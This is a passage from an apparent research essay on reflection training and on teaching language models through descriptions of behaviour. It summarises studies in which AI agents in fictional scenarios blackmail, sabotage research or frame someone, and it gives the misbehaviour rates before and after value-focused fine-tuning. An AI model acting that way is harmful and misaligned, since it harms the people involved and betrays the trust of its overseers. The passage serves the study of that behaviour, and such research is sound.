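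Researchers have arrived at similar methods without the theory. In *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models using only critiques the models had written of their own answers. They wanted to fix superficial reflections that used computation without improving the answer. But their models reflect in writing as they work, so an improvement could come through the text without involving silent reasoning.

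Nanda's objection is persuasive about the improved scores but less so about the ablation. The workspace account predicts that the improvement will depend on representations of words the model could say, and on the fabrication test it mostly did. A theory about character allows this result, because an honest character might well be represented partly by the concept of honesty, but doesn't require it.

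Two further experiments could help distinguish between the explanations. One would shuffle the reflections, so that the model learned to give each one after the wrong task. If a general change of character explains the result, shuffled reflections should work almost as well as matched ones. The other would train ethical reflections only on coding tasks and ordinary ones on everything else. If the workspace account is right, the model should be more honest in coding than elsewhere, whereas a general change of character should affect both.

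Dehaene and Naccache write that the method reshapes the contents of the J-space "specifically and directly". "Directly" overstates it, because the training adjusts weights to make certain sentences more likely, without reference to the J-space. The change may not be specific either, because narrow fine-tuning can leave a constant trace on all kinds of text. Measuring the same ethical words while the model processes recipes or weather reports would show whether that happened here.

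### Training on descriptions of behaviour

Reflection training belongs to a line of work on whether models act on what they have read about themselves. In *Taken out of context* (2023), Lukas Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned models on descriptions of fictional chatbots, including one called Pangolin that answers in German. The training included no examples of Pangolin's answers, but a model later told to respond as Pangolin could do so in German. This worked only when the training text described each chatbot in many wordings, and larger models did better.

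These experiments reverse the ones in which fine-tuned models described habits they had learned from examples.

Anthropic has since used descriptions to train its commercial models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied the blackmail scenario and other fictional ones in which an AI agent can reach its goal by doing something unethical. Fine-tuning on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems that behave well reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

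They also compared training on good actions with training on the reasons for them. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved, averaged over scenarios involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Training examples | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| The assistant resists a similar temptation | 15% |
| The assistant resists and reasons about its values | About 3% |
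| The assistant advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | About 1% |

The last row is closest to reflection training. The model learned to explain what somebody else should do, and its own actions changed. Most of the benefit depended on a final step in which a model rewrote each piece of advice to fit the constitution. Without that step, the rate was 19 per cent.

This is good evidence that teaching a model to give reasons can change its behaviour, but it doesn't show that the model reasons silently with what it learned. Models often write out their reasoning before they act in these scenarios, so training could have changed the action by changing the written reasoning. Reflection training is a better test of silent reasoning because the trained model never writes a reflection during the evaluation.

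A model can also learn to report facts about Claude without treating all of them as facts about itself. Kutasov and colleagues found that models trained on the constitution answered "what does Claude think" and "what do you think" differently. The gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

A later study, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), casts doubt on whether descriptions can serve a more ambitious purpose, controlling what a model learns from examples. In model spec midtraining, developers first train a model on documents that connect a preference with a broader value, then fine-tune it on examples of the preference, hoping it will adopt the value as its reason. The study tried this on six models. One set of documents connected cream cheese with affordability, and another connected it with America. Some versions of each model then learned from examples that favoured cream cheese.

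If the documents supply the reason for the preference, the examples should strengthen the value more in models that have read the documents. For a trait $T$, such as favouring America, the extra effect is

$$(T_{\text{both}} - T_{\text{documents}}) - (T_{\text{examples}} - T_{\text{neither}})$$

where each subscript says what the model was trained on. If the two kinds of training simply add up, the result is zero. The study found strong evidence that the documents changed the models by themselves, but only weak evidence of this extra effect, and the results varied a lot between models. So a description can change behaviour without becoming the reason for what a model later learns to do.

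### Tendencies learned without words

Reflection training shows that at least some of what a model has learned to say on reflection also affects what it does silently, but not that the model can say everything that affects its silent behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues started with principles written in words, and the vocabulary already had tokens for the main concepts. A tendency that training builds up through rewards may have neither written principles nor existing tokens to start from.

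The method also can't show that a model's explanations are accurate. The reflections applied principles to a task, and nobody checked them against the causes of what the model had done. If the model later acts on those principles, its behaviour will match its words because training changed the behaviour to fit them. That match wouldn't show that the model can accurately report what it does or why.

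*Would this change your answer?* (2026) trains models in that second direction. After responding to a prompt, a model sees a claim about how a particular change to the prompt would affect its behaviour, and answers yes or no. Researchers can check the answer by making the change and running the model again. A much more capable model investigates the behaviour and produces the training data, so if the smaller model's predictions improve, it may have learned the stronger model's ideas about language models rather than how to consult its own internal state.

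Whether a wordless tendency can become reportable depends partly on whether the model has a concept for it. The models trained on risky choices could name their habit, probably because they already had a concept of risk. Reporting is harder when a model has no general concept for a habit, such as overusing semicolons, or has one that the habit doesn't activate. Training the model to say "I use too many semicolons" would produce a correct report, but the model might only have memorised the sentence.

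To rule out memorisation, researchers could repeat the add-on experiment by Shenoy and colleagues with habits of this kind. They would need to question each model before it had written anything in which it could notice its habit. Correct answers would suggest that training can connect a wordless habit to the representations the model uses for reports.

A model's semicolon habit would also be a good test of reflection training. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether the method can teach anything more specific than a tendency to consider ethical principles in certain situations. If the habit doesn't depend on the J-space, the workspace account predicts that training the model to reflect on its punctuation will change what it says about semicolons but not how many it uses. If the training also reduces its semicolon use, either the habit depends on the J-space or reflection training can change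 behaviour by another route.
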